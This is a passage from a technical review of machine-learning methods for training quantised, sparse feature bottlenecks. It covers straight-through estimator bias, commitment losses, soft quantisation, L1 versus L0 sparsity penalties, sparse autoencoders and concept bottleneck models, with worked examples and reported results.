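and repeats this cycle of ten steps indefinitely. The output is 1 at the three values in bold, or 30% of the time. That fraction has to equal the target, because if the output is 1 for a fraction $p$ of the steps, the rises and falls cancel only when $0.06(1-p)=0.14p$. A smaller learning rate keeps $w$ closer to 0.5 but leaves the fraction at 30%.

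The output is therefore correct on average but wrong at every step. Its average loss is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$, more than twice the loss of 0.09 from leaving the output at 0.

*Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022) reports the same oscillation in the weights of an image classifier, MobileNetV2, regardless of the learning rate. *Reducing the Side-Effects of Oscillations in Training of Quantized YOLO Networks* (2023) finds that the scale factors, which set the step size, also oscillate, including those for activations. If a bottleneck learns its step size, the values of its levels might therefore fail to settle.

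Unlike $w$, which is a free number, a bottleneck feature depends on encoder weights that all inputs share. But some inputs will still have an ideal value between two levels, and the level such an input ends on may depend on exactly when training stopped. Anyone interpreting the features would benefit from checking whether an input's levels agree across the last few saved versions of the network.

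### What the biased gradient approximates

The STE is biased, meaning that its average is not the true gradient of the loss. It helps to compare it with a case where a true gradient exists. Suppose a feature is random, taking the value 1 with probability $p=\sigma(a)$ and 0 otherwise, and let $f(q)$ be the loss. The expected loss is $p\,f(1)+(1-p)f(0)$. This is a smooth function of $a$, with derivative

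$$\big(f(1)-f(0)\big)\frac{dp}{da}.$$

On average, the STE (here with the sigmoid factor) instead gives

$$\big((1-p)f'(0)+p\,f'(1)\big)\frac{dp}{da}.$$

It replaces the difference in loss between the two outputs with the slope of the loss at whichever output occurred. This is exact if $f$ is a straight line. In the first example, the difference is $-1$ and the slope at 0 is $-2$, so the slope has the right sign but the wrong size. In the second, the difference is $0.40$, which favours an output of 0, but the slope at 0 is $-0.6$, which favours 1.

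Bengio and colleagues state that the STE has the right sign with only one layer of hard-threshold neurons, but that this is not guaranteed with more. The second example shows that the sign can be wrong even with one layer. The slopes at both levels have the right sign if the loss only rises, or only falls, between them, which is more likely when the levels are close together.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, prove the general result for a choice among $n$ levels. The network draws a one-hot vector $D$, which equals $I_i$ (with its 1 in position $i$) with probability $\pi_i$, and the probabilities are a softmax of the parameters $\theta$. The true gradient of the expected loss is

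$$\sum_i\sum_j \pi_j\big(f(I_i)-f(I_j)\big)\frac{d\pi_i}{d\theta},$$

and the average STE gradient is the same expression with each difference $f(I_i)-f(I_j)$ replaced by $\nabla f(I_j)\cdot(I_i-I_j)$. This makes the STE a first-order approximation. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) restates the result neatly: the STE is an unbiased estimate of a first-order approximation to the gradient.

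The theorem assumes that the network samples its levels from a softmax, that $f$ is differentiable, and that the backward pass uses the ordinary softmax derivative. It doesn't cover deterministic rounding or other surrogates. The first-order approximation may also be inaccurate, because such approximations are good over short distances and two different one-hot vectors are always $\sqrt2$ apart.

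Liu and colleagues tested the STE on a problem much like the second example, with 128 random binary variables and a target of 0.45 for each. It did poorly whether the errors were squared or raised to the power 1.5 or 3. The formulas above explain why it did poorly with squared errors. The average STE gradient is zero when each variable is 1 with probability 0.45, which gives a loss of about 0.248 per variable. Setting every variable to 0 would lower the loss to about 0.203.

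Their alternative, ReinMax, averages the slopes at both ends of each jump. In the second example the slopes are $-0.6$ and $1.4$, and their average is $0.4$, the true difference. The average is exact for any quadratic loss, and the method needs no second derivatives and almost no extra time. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) aims to reduce the random variation in such estimators.

Random features have an unbiased gradient estimate, but it often works worse in practice than the STE. Bengio and colleagues show that for a feature $h$ that is 1 with probability $\sigma(a)$, $(h-\sigma(a))\,\ell$ equals the true gradient on average, where $\ell$ is the total loss. Because the loss is a single number, the effects of all the other random features add noise to the estimate. The STE instead uses a separate slope for each feature.

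They compared the STE with the unbiased estimator in a classifier of handwritten digits, in which 2,000 on-or-off units, about 10% of them active at a time, switched parts of the network on and off. The STE gave a test error of 1.39%, against 1.89% for the unbiased estimator, which also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for those units. A version with continuous ReLU units had an error of 1.60%, which is about 21 more misclassified images than the STE version in a test set of 10,000. This shows that a sparse binary layer can be trained with the STE, but it is weak evidence that such a layer is better than a continuous one.

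### Which surrogate works best?

Yin and colleagues ask when a step along the STE gradient lowers the loss. They study a small network with binary features,

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\mathbf 1[z_i^\top w>0],$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are patches of one input, all patches share the weights $w$, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A second network of the same form, with fixed weights $v^*$ and $w^*$, supplies the correct answers. The theorem assumes squared error, inputs whose entries are independent standard Gaussians, unlimited data, a small enough learning rate, and weights $w$ that never shrink towards zero.

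Under those assumptions, training with the derivative of a ReLU or a clipped ReLU lowers the loss at every step and converges to a minimum or a saddle point (a flat point that is not a minimum). The identity surrogate has no such guarantee, and it fails near certain local minima if there are at least two patches and the entries of $v^*$ do not sum to zero.

On average, the identity gradient never points against the true gradient. But near the poor minima, where $w$ points in the opposite direction to $w^*$, the downhill part of each step shrinks to zero while the step itself does not, so the loss starts to rise. Leaving these minima might do no harm, and at the best solution the identity gradient does vanish in this model.

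In experiments that give a more practical warning, they trained image classifiers with rounded activations and continuous weights, starting from ordinary trained networks. The table gives accuracy in percent, on handwritten digits for LeNet-5 and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) for the other two networks.

| Surrogate | LeNet-5, 2 bits | VGG-11, 2 bits | ResNet-20, 2 bits | ResNet-20, 4 bits |
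|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 98.49 | 86.58 | 46.52 | 54.16 |
| ReLU | 99.24 | 88.69 | 48.05 | 86.59 |
| Clipped ReLU | 99.23 | 90.92 | 88.39 | 91.24 |

The choice of surrogate hardly matters in the shallow LeNet-5 but is decisive in the 20-layer network. Yin and colleagues then took the good 4-bit solutions found with the other two surrogates and continued training with the identity surrogate. Even at a tiny learning rate, the loss rose substantially within 20 epochs (passes through the data), and accuracy never recovered. So the identity surrogate can drive a network away from a good solution as well as fail to find one. A single bottleneck should suffer less than these networks, which round activations at many depths, but clipping has no drawback and seems the safer choice.

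*Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) argues that elaborate surrogates add little to the plain STE. Its proof compares two training runs for rounded weights and bounds how far apart they can drift. The two results are compatible because a surrogate for a weight rescales that weight's updates, much as a different learning rate would, while a surrogate for a feature gives some inputs more influence than others over the encoder's shared weights. The feature surrogate can therefore change the direction of the update as well as its size.

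### How the levels affect learning

In *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025) analyse how the number of levels and their range affect training over time. They study linear regression with rounded weights and inputs, trained with the identity surrogate. They assume Gaussian inputs, correct answers given by a linear rule plus noise, a fresh example at every step, and a number of inputs that tends to infinity. To make the equations solvable, they also assume that the part of the weight vector unrelated to the correct rule stays randomly spread in all directions.

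The error then follows a definite curve, staying flat for a long time before dropping suddenly and levelling off. A flat loss early in training therefore doesn't mean the STE has failed. In simulations with rounded weights, 900 inputs were enough to match the theory closely. More quantisation levels lowered the final error, while too narrow a range slowed training and raised the final error.

For very small learning rates, they find that rounding the weights adds

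$$\sigma^2\Delta^2 p(1-p)$$

to the final error. Here $\Delta$ is the step, $p$ is how far the ideal weight lies between two levels as a fraction of the step, and $\sigma^2$ is the mean square of the rounded inputs. The formula applies when the ideal weight is inside the range and not exactly on a level. With $\Delta=1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $p=0.3$ it gives 0.21, the same as the average loss in the second worked example. The single hovering number turns out to be a fair model of what happens to thousands of weights at once.

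Halving the step would cut this error to about a quarter but nearly double the number of levels a reader has to interpret. The model has no hidden features, so the result applies to a bottleneck only by analogy.

### Keeping features close to their levels

The STE gradient doesn't depend on where a feature lies between two thresholds. Values of 0.51 and 1.49 both round to 1 and receive the same gradient. In the first worked example, $w$ ended at 0.6, close enough to the threshold that a small change elsewhere in an encoder could push it back across.

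*Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) measures the error in the STE gradient by comparing it with the gradient the encoder would receive without rounding. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the two differ by at most $K\lVert x-q(x)\rVert$. For 512 features with a step of 0.25, the rounding error $\lVert x-q(x)\rVert$ can be as large as 2.8. If only five features are active and the rest are exactly zero, it is at most 0.28, so sparsity should also make the STE more accurate.

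A commitment loss reduces the rounding error directly, by adding the penalty

$$\beta\,\lVert x-\mathrm{sg}(q(x))\rVert^2 ,$$

which pulls each feature towards its current level. It can also stop the hovering. In the second worked example, the total gradient while the output is 0 becomes $-0.6+2\beta w$. With $\beta=1$ this is zero at $w=0.3$, where $w$ comes to rest with the correct output. If $\beta$ is below 0.6, the pull is too weak and $w$ still crosses the threshold. Above 1.4, a $w$ that starts near 1 stays there, although 0 would be better. A strong commitment loss can thus freeze features at whatever level they happened to start on. Values from 0.25 to 2 are typical, but the right one depends on the scale of the task loss.

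Huh and colleagues also moved the entries of a learned codebook closer to the encoder's outputs before each update of the rest of the network. This raised accuracy by 3.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three image classifiers, which supports the idea that rounding error harms training.

The gradient without rounding is not always the best one for training, though. When Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) gave it to the encoder in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, using a second pass through the network, the reconstructed images got worse. They suggest that the encoder was then training for an ordinary autoencoder while the decoder trained for a quantised one. Huh and colleagues also caution that the gap between the two gradients can fall to zero when an encoder collapses onto a handful of codes.

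Fifty and colleagues' rotation trick makes the gradient depend on position in another way. If an encoder produces the vector $e$ and the nearest codebook entry is $q$, then some rotation $R$, followed by a rescaling, turns $e$ into $q$. The network computes

$$\tilde q = \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{\lVert q\rVert}{\lVert e\rVert}R\right)e ,$$

which equals $q$ in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the gradient undergoes the corresponding rotation and rescaling, so it keeps its angle to the vector instead of its absolute direction. Two vectors in the same cell can then move apart, perhaps into unused cells, or closer together.

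The trick suits learned codebooks better than sparse grids. Fifty and colleagues warn that it works badly when vectors are close to zero. Applied to one positive feature at a time, it would reduce to multiplying the gradient by $q/x$, which is zero whenever the feature rounds to zero. Most features in a sparse layer round to zero, so they would get no gradient for learning when to become active.

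### Replacing rounding with noise or a smooth curve

Another approach is to train on something that has a true gradient and switch to rounding afterwards. The simplest version, common in learned image compression, adds random noise $u$, spread evenly between $-\Delta/2$ and $\Delta/2$, in place of rounding. The noise has about the same size as rounding error. With a step of 1, the expected loss $\mathbb E[f(x+u)]$ has the derivative

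$$f(x+\tfrac12)-f(x-\tfrac12).$$

At the threshold $x=0.5$ this equals $f(1)-f(0)$, the difference that the STE approximates. With a target of 0.3 and squared error, the expected loss is $(x-0.3)^2+\tfrac1{12}$, so training moves $x$ to 0.3, which rounds to 0, the integer with the lowest loss.

The drawback is that $G$ trains on inputs it will never receive after training. This matters more for sparse features than for dense ones. If 507 of 512 features are inactive, $G$ receives 507 random numbers during training but 507 exact zeros once the features are rounded.

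Noise can also help revive inactive features. Bengio and colleagues tested a ReLU with noise added to its input, so a unit that is normally off sometimes turns on and receives a gradient. The noisy ReLU had a lower validation error than a noiseless one (1.52% against 1.66%) but a higher test error (1.87% against 1.60%), so it is unclear whether the noise improves accuracy.

Soft quantisation replaces the staircase with a smooth curve. Ichikawa and colleagues write one as

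$$q_T(x) = a+\Delta\sum_k \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-t_k}{T}\right),$$

where $a$ is the lowest level, the $t_k$ are the thresholds, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The temperature $T$ sets how gradual each step is. With one threshold at 0.5 and $T=0.2$, a feature of 0.4 produces an output of 0.31 and a slope of 1.8. At $T=0.02$ the output is almost exactly 0, but the slope is below 0.0001. A high temperature lets the encoder learn, and a low one makes the output discrete. Annealing starts high and lowers $T$ during training.

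Early in training, the layer can output values between the levels, such as 0.31, and $G$ can learn to use the exact value. This is a risk for interpretability because, if $T$ never gets close enough to zero, the finished layer only looks discrete and still passes on graded information. The reported accuracy of such a network should therefore be measured with hard rounding.

Gumbel-softmax applies a similar idea to random choices. The encoder produces one score per level, adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, and applies a softmax at temperature $\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the result becomes a one-hot vector that selects each level with the probability given by a softmax of the original scores. The straight-through version passes the one-hot vector to $G$ and uses the softmax output only for the gradient, so $G$ never receives a blend of levels.

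Liu and colleagues found that Gumbel methods work best with $\tau$ at or below 1 and the sampled STE with $\tau$ at or above 1. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias of Gumbel methods but not of the sampled STE, where a high temperature only smooths the gradient. Both methods sample, so the same input can produce different levels on different runs, and one has to choose the most likely level before interpreting the features.

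### Gradient grafting for rule networks

The STE fails altogether in some networks because even $G$ has no useful slope at discrete points. *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learner for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in networks made of logical rules, where a weight of 1 or 0 determines whether a condition belongs to a rule.

If a rule requires three conditions and two are false, removing either false condition leaves the other, so the rule's output stays at 0 and the gradient for every weight is zero. Wang and colleagues use a smooth version of "and", the product of $1-w_j(1-h_j)$ over all conditions, where $h_j$ is 1 if condition $j$ is true. With weights of 0.6 instead of 1, each false condition contributes a factor of 0.4, and the derivative with respect to either false condition's weight is $-0.4$, so the smooth copy of the rule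 has a nonzero gradient to train on.

Gradient grafting combines the two copies. If $\bar Y$ is the output of the discrete network and $\hat Y$ that of its continuous copy, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell(\bar Y)}{\partial \bar Y}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat Y}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first factor measures the error of the network that people will actually read, and the second shows how to change its parameters. On three datasets, with the same network each time, grafting converged faster and more steadily than three alternatives, and the STE did not converge at all. The update is still a heuristic, since the two factors come from different networks, and it could mislead if their outputs diverged.

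### How the methods compare

The table shows autoencoder results, and lower is better in every row. The first row gives a bound on how badly the model predicts the data. The second and third give the squared error of reconstructed images, in thousandths. The remaining rows give the Fréchet distance, which measures how far the overall statistics of reconstructed images are from those of real ones.

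| Test | STE | Gumbel-softmax | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, average of six layer sizes (Liu and colleagues) | 116.72 | 105.20 | 103.21 (ReinMax) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (Huh and colleagues) | 5.65 | 6.16 | 4.73 (improved codebook updates) |
| Celebrity faces (Huh and colleagues) | 10.02 | 7.34 | 7.78 (improved codebook updates) |
| ImageNet, simple autoencoder, 8,192 codes (Fifty and colleagues) | 19.0 | 28.6 | 16.5 (rotation trick) |
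| ImageNet, VQGAN, 8,192 codes (Fifty and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.27 (rotation trick) |
| ImageNet, VQGAN, 16,384 codes (Fifty and colleagues) | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 (rotation trick) |

Gumbel-softmax beat the STE at all six sizes in the first test but in only two of the other five tests. The most likely explanation is that "STE" refers to two different methods. In the first test, the network samples its codes at random. In the others, it always takes the nearest code, and a commitment loss keeps the encoder's outputs close to that code.

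The last row also shows that the gain depends heavily on whether training with the STE had gone wrong. There, the STE used only 2% of the codebook, against 27% with the rotation trick. With a smaller codebook that the STE already used in full, the improvement was from 19.0 to 16.5. A fixed grid has no codebook entries to abandon, so the largest gains in the table probably don't carry over to it. For a single rounded layer with a fixed range, the clipped STE with a moderate commitment loss looks like a sensible default, although none of these experiments tested that combination on sparse features.

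## What does an L1 penalty add once features are quantised?

The L1 penalty makes most features zero, which rounding alone doesn't do. It affects quantised features differently from continuous ones.

### Soft thresholding and shrinkage

Suppose the task alone would give a feature the value $a$, and moving it to $z$ costs $\tfrac12(z-a)^2$. Real task losses are more complicated, but many look roughly like this near a minimum. With an L1 penalty, the total cost is

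$$\tfrac12(z-a)^2+\lambda|z| .$$

Take a positive $a$. A negative $z$ makes both terms larger than they are at zero, so the best $z$ is zero or positive. For $z>0$ the slope of the cost is $z-a+\lambda$. If $a>\lambda$, the slope is zero at $z=a-\lambda$, which is the minimum. If $a\le\lambda$, the slope is positive for every $z>0$, so the minimum is at $z=0$. Negative values of $a$ mirror this, and the full solution is

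$$S_\lambda(a)=\begin{cases}a-\lambda & \text{if } a>\lambda,\\ 0 & \text{if } |a|\le\lambda,\\ a+\lambda & \text{if } a<-\lambda.\end{cases}$$

This is soft thresholding. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, apply it repeatedly to recover signals from indirect measurements. (Their cost has no ½, so their threshold is half the penalty's coefficient.)

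The zeros appear because the L1 penalty pulls a feature towards zero with the same force $\lambda$ however small the feature is. A squared penalty, $\tfrac12\lambda z^2$, pulls with force $\lambda z$, which shrinks as $z$ approaches zero. Its solution, $a/(1+\lambda)$, is zero only when $a$ is. With $\lambda=0.3$, a feature of 0.2 becomes exactly 0 under L1 but only shrinks to about 0.15 under the squared penalty.

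The penalty also weakens features that the network clearly needs, a side effect called shrinkage. With $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the solution is 0.7, so the feature loses 30% of its strength. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why this is hard to avoid in an SAE with ReLU features. An inactive feature often has a small positive value before the ReLU instead of a negative one. The ReLU can remove these false positives only if the encoder lowers all of the feature's values, including those on inputs where it should be strong.

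### The same problem on a grid

Now let $z$ be only 0 or 1. The cost is $\tfrac12a^2$ at 0 and $\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\lambda$ at 1. Choosing 1 is better when

$$\tfrac12a^2>\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\lambda,\qquad\text{that is, when } a>\tfrac12+\lambda .$$

With $\lambda=0.3$ the threshold is 0.8, so $a=1$ still gives an output of 1. Without the penalty the threshold would be 0.5, as in ordinary rounding. The penalty therefore raises the threshold for turning the feature on but doesn't change its value once it is on.

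This resembles hard thresholding, which either leaves a number unchanged or sets it to zero. For continuous features, hard thresholding is the solution when every non-zero value has the same penalty $\lambda$. Keeping $a$ then adds $\lambda$ to the objective and setting it to zero adds $\tfrac12a^2$, so the threshold is $\sqrt{2\lambda}$.

With more than two levels, some shrinkage returns. On a grid with levels $0,\Delta,2\Delta,\dots$, moving from $k\Delta$ up to $(k+1)\Delta$ lowers the cost only if $a>(k+\tfrac12)\Delta+\lambda$. The penalty raises every threshold by $\lambda$, which is equivalent to subtracting $\lambda$ from $a$ and then rounding to the nearest level. With $\Delta=0.25$ and $\lambda=0.3$, a feature of 1 falls to 0.75. A feature exactly on a level stays there if $\lambda$ is less than half a step, so coarse grids prevent shrinkage better than fine ones.

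### L1 as a count of active features

If the grid contains zero and its largest absolute level is $M$, every active feature adds at least $\Delta$ and at most $M$ to the L1 norm, so

$$\Delta\,\lVert q\rVert_0\le\lVert q\rVert_1\le M\,\lVert q\rVert_0 ,$$

where $\lVert q\rVert_0$ is the L0 count. When the levels are 0 and 1, $\Delta=M=1$ and the two are equal.

Continuous features have no such lower bound, so a thousand features of 0.001 have the same L1 norm as one feature of 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) report cases in which training an SAE for twice as long with half as many features changed the L1 norm by less than 1% but cut the L0 count by 30%. On-or-off features with the same L1 norm must have the same L0 count, but on a 4-bit grid the count can still vary somewhat, since an L1 norm of 15 could come from one feature at the top level or fifteen at the lowest non-zero one.

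A full one-hot code has a constant L1 norm, so an L1 penalty has to leave out the entries for level zero. The remaining entries for a feature sum to 1 if it is active and to 0 if it isn't. Their L1 norm across all features therefore equals the number of active features (the L0 norm) for any number of levels, and the penalty is the same for high and low levels.

Ali and colleagues tested the penalty on rounded features directly by training the same quantised image classifier with and without it. The penalty had a weight of 0.001, and the classification loss had a weight of 2. Adding the penalty raised their F1-based score for how well features match human attributes by 1.6 points out of 100 on bird species and by 3.0 to 3.5 points on three other datasets. One of the larger gains came with 1-bit features, where the penalty just counts the nonzero features. Classification accuracy rose slightly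 on two datasets and fell slightly on the other two, by about half a point at most. The gains in the attribute score are consistent across datasets but small, and the comparison has no error bars.

### How the penalty reaches the encoder

Ali and colleagues apply the penalty after rounding, so its gradient passes through the straight-through estimator (STE). Suppose the levels are whole numbers and a positive feature $x$ rounds to $q$. If $q$ is 1 or more, the gradient of $\lambda|q|$ is $\lambda$, and the STE passes it to $x$. If $q$ is 0, common software sets the gradient of $|q|$ to 0, so the penalty stops lowering $x$. The penalty alone would therefore leave $x$ just below 0.5, where a small change elsewhere in the encoder could make it round to 1 again.

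For non-negative features, one could instead write the penalty as a plain sum, $\lambda\sum_i q_i$. This has the same value, but its slope is $\lambda$ even at zero, so inactive features keep decreasing until they reach the bottom of the range.

Applying the penalty before rounding avoids the STE, because $\lambda|x|$ has a true gradient. Inactive features then move towards exact zero, which is half a step from the threshold. But active features also move down within their cells. On this grid, values from 0.5 to 1.5 round to 1, so the penalty on a feature that outputs 1 is smallest just above 0.5. This halves the minimum penalty on an active feature, from a whole step to half a step, and active features may hover around the threshold. A commitment loss can pull them back towards the level.

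Penalising the L0 count directly doesn't work with a plain straight-through estimator (STE), because the count is flat on either side of zero and so has no gradient for the STE to pass back. On a 0-or-1 code, L1 equals the count but has a gradient, so it is the convenient choice.

### Evading the penalty

A network with continuous features can lower its L1 penalty without becoming sparser. If the encoder divides the features $(2,1)$ by ten and the next layer multiplies its weights by ten, the output is unchanged, two features are still active, and the L1 norm falls from 3 to 0.3. SAE training needs a safeguard against this. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each feature's decoder vector at 1. Anthropic later let the lengths vary and multiplied each feature by its vector's length in the penalty,

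$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert_2 ,$$

which rescaling leaves unchanged. They believed this was their most important change to SAE training. Neither safeguard carries over easily to a classifier whose later part $G$ has several layers, because any of those layers could restore the scale.

Even without an extra constraint, a fixed grid limits how far the network can lower the L1 penalty by scaling down its features. Dividing $(2,1)$ by ten gives $(0.2,0.1)$, which rounds to $(0,0)$ and loses the information. The network can still use level 1 where it would otherwise use level 3 and let $G$ enlarge its weights. With $L$ levels from zero upwards, this reduces the penalty by at most a factor of $L-1$, so with two levels there is no reduction.

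The protection disappears if training can also change the step size, since a smaller step lowers the penalty on every active feature. Ali and colleagues' step size depends on the range of the data, but they penalise the whole-number outputs, so shrinking all the features together changes neither the outputs nor the penalty. One very large feature could still reduce the penalty by widening the step until the others round to zero.

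Even a penalty that counts active features exactly can favour features that are hard to interpret. Suppose concept A occurs alone in 5% of inputs, B alone in another 5%, and both in 20%. With one feature for each concept, an average of 0.5 features are active per input. With three features, for "A alone", "B alone" and "both", the average is 0.3. If the layer is wide enough, the penalty therefore favours the second code, in which no single feature is active whenever A is present.

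### Features that never turn on

A $\lambda$ that is too large can switch features off permanently. In the 0-or-1 problem, if $a$ never exceeds 1, any $\lambda$ of ½ or more keeps the feature off for every input. Lowering $\lambda$ later may not turn it back on, because a clipped STE, or a ReLU before the quantiser, can block its gradient.

Anthropic start $\lambda$ at zero and raise it steadily over the first 5% of training, which gives features time to become useful before the penalty grows large. With this and their other changes, fewer than 1% of features were dead (inactive on 10 million samples) at the end of training. They did not test each change separately, so the gradual increase may not be the only cause.

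In their experiments, a larger penalty also made the features sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. For the MLP layer of a one-layer language model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features (L0) from 100 to 20, out of 131,072. The share of the model's cross-entropy loss that the reconstruction recovered fell from 98.3% to 91.4%. The same $\lambda$ can give different counts in different layers, so anyone who wants a particular number of active features has to find $\lambda$ by trial and error. At $\lambda=5$, about 39 features were active in that layer, compared with 70 in an MLP layer of a four-layer model.

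### Top-k and trained thresholds

Other routes to sparsity include SPARLING's extreme activation sparsity and entropy penalties on binary codes, but SAE research has mostly replaced L1 with methods that separate whether a feature is active from how strong it is. Gated SAEs (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*) do this with two encoder paths and apply the L1 penalty only to the path that turns features on. They needed half as many active features as standard SAEs for a similar reconstruction error.

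The top-k rule fixes the number of active features in advance, needs no penalty and causes no shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compares several remedies for shrinkage and finds top-k the best overall. But top-k gives a simple input as many active features as a complicated one, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls a rigid constraint.

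JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, let the number of active features vary. Each feature has a learned threshold $\theta$. Values above it pass through unchanged and the rest become zero, as in hard thresholding. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the L0 count.

For a single input, this loss is flat as $\theta$ changes, except where a feature switches on or off. Averaged over all inputs, however, it is smooth, and its derivative is

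$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\mathcal L]}{\partial\theta}=(B-\lambda)\,p(\theta).$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the density of the feature's values at the threshold, and $B$ is the average increase in squared error from switching the feature off when its value equals the threshold. If these borderline activations reduce the error by less than $\lambda$, the threshold rises and removes them.

Training estimates the derivative from the examples whose values fall within a narrow window around $\theta$. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The penalty trains only the thresholds, while the encoder's other weights learn from the reconstruction error alone. The same method should work for on-or-off features, whose output is 1 above $\theta$ and 0 below.

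Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, on the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as top-k SAEs at the same L0 count, and better than gated SAEs. This seems to conflict with the earlier comparison that favoured top-k, but the learned-threshold method in that comparison used a different surrogate gradient. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, adopted JumpReLU.

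The improvement in reconstruction did not make the features easier to read. Five people rated 405 features without knowing which method had produced them, and the three methods scored about the same. An automated test on about 1,000 features per SAE found only small differences.

An L0 penalty discourages active features but doesn't fix how many there are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also tried penalising the distance from a target count, with the term $\lambda(\lVert f\rVert_0/L_0^{\text{target}}-1)^2$. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a similar penalty with noise added to the features before the threshold. With a target of 256, the actual count fell as low as 122 at high noise and overshot by 30% at another noise level, while top-k's count stayed fixed throughout.

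### Random gates and learned masks

Another approach gives each feature a gate that is random during training, so that the expected L0 count has a true gradient. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) uses gates to select the words of a beer review from which a classifier predicts the rating. With plain 0-or-1 gates, the L0 count is their sum, but when those gates are random, the gradient estimates are noisy.

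Their alternative draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly (to between −0.1 and 1.1, for example), and clips the result back to between 0 and 1. Exact zeros and ones then occur with positive probability. With one setting that they illustrate, about 16% of the draws are exactly 0 and 21% exactly 1. The probability of a zero has a simple formula, so the expected count

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert z\rVert_0=\sum_i\big(1-P(z_i=0)\big)$$

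is differentiable. To reach a chosen selection rate, training raises $\lambda$ when the gates select too many words and lowers it when they select too few.

For opinions about the beer's palate, human annotators had marked 89.8% of the words these gates selected, compared with 80.5% for 0-or-1 gates that selected the same share of the text. But these gates can also stop partway between 0 and 1, and a partly open gate passes on graded information that a strictly discrete layer would remove.

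Concept bottleneck models often use learned binary masks. These image classifiers first score a list of named concepts, such as "red bill", and then add up weighted scores to choose a class. In *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023), a small extra layer computes from the image the probability that each concept is used. A penalty keeps these probabilities close to a small constant $\alpha$.

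Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2024), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, build on this with $\alpha=10^{-4}$ and a penalty weight $\beta=10^{-4}$. A concept that is certain to be used then adds $\beta\ln(1/\alpha)\approx0.0009$ to the loss, and one that is certain not to be used adds almost nothing. The penalty is therefore close to an L0 count, but it uses each concept's probability of being used instead of a threshold.

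### Sparse weights and sparse features

Panousis and colleagues object to putting the L1 penalty on the class weights, which is the more usual practice in concept models. A zero weight removes a concept from every image of a class, and a concept whose weights are all zero disappears entirely. With per-image masks, they found concepts that were active for only one or two images in a class, and they expect L1 on the weights would have eliminated these. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) also reports that, with sparse weights, the classifier came to rely too heavily on a single concept. It adds a gate for each image and randomly drops concepts during training.

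The objection doesn't apply to an L1 penalty on features, because the penalty acts on each input separately. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compares three kinds of per-image mask, trained with an L1 penalty, an L0 penalty on random gates, or the probability-based penalty above. The concept scores come either from a predictor trained on labelled attributes or from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The table gives results for bird photographs with 312 possible attributes. "Correct" is the share of active concepts that human labels confirm.

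| Concept scores | Penalty | Active concepts | Correct | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | L1 | 18 | 47% | 77.3% |
| Trained predictor | L0 | 49 | 34% | 80.0% |
| Trained predictor | Probability-based | 11 | 54% | 77.5% |
| CLIP | L1 | 8 | 18% | 68.8% |
| CLIP | L0 | 51 | 15% | 83.2% |
| CLIP | Probability-based | 14 | 18% | 76.4% |

The rows have different numbers of active concepts because Panousis and Marcos chose each model's threshold to maximise a combined score. At equal sparsity, the three penalties gave similar species accuracy, and the probability-based one was slightly better on correctness. The source of the concept scores mattered far more than the penalty. In two example photographs, about 30 of the 312 attributes were present, so random choices would be right about 10% of the time. CLIP's choices were not much better, yet the most accurate classifier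 in the table used them.

In methods that apply sparsity globally instead of per image, only 10% to 17% of active concepts were correct. The fair comparison is with the per-image masks that also use CLIP, which reached 18%, so this result is not strong support for the objection to sparse class weights.

A plain model that thresholds the trained predictor's scores, with no learned mask, had the highest share of correct concepts (65%), but its accuracy was only 62%. Learning which concepts to use therefore made the classifier more accurate but the concepts less often correct. Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, correctness and accuracy. Panousis and Marcos list a Clarity of 0.63 for the plain model, but the harmonic mean of its three figures is 0.71, almost the same as the best masked model's 0.72.

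They also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images and asked whether the classification was likely to be right. People's confidence in a model correlated strongly with the share of correct concepts (0.94) but less clearly with sparsity (0.63). The reported p-values imply that only eight models were compared, which is too few to rule out an effect of sparsity. The study also measured confidence instead of understanding.

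## Can such a bottleneck recover attributes that nobody labelled?

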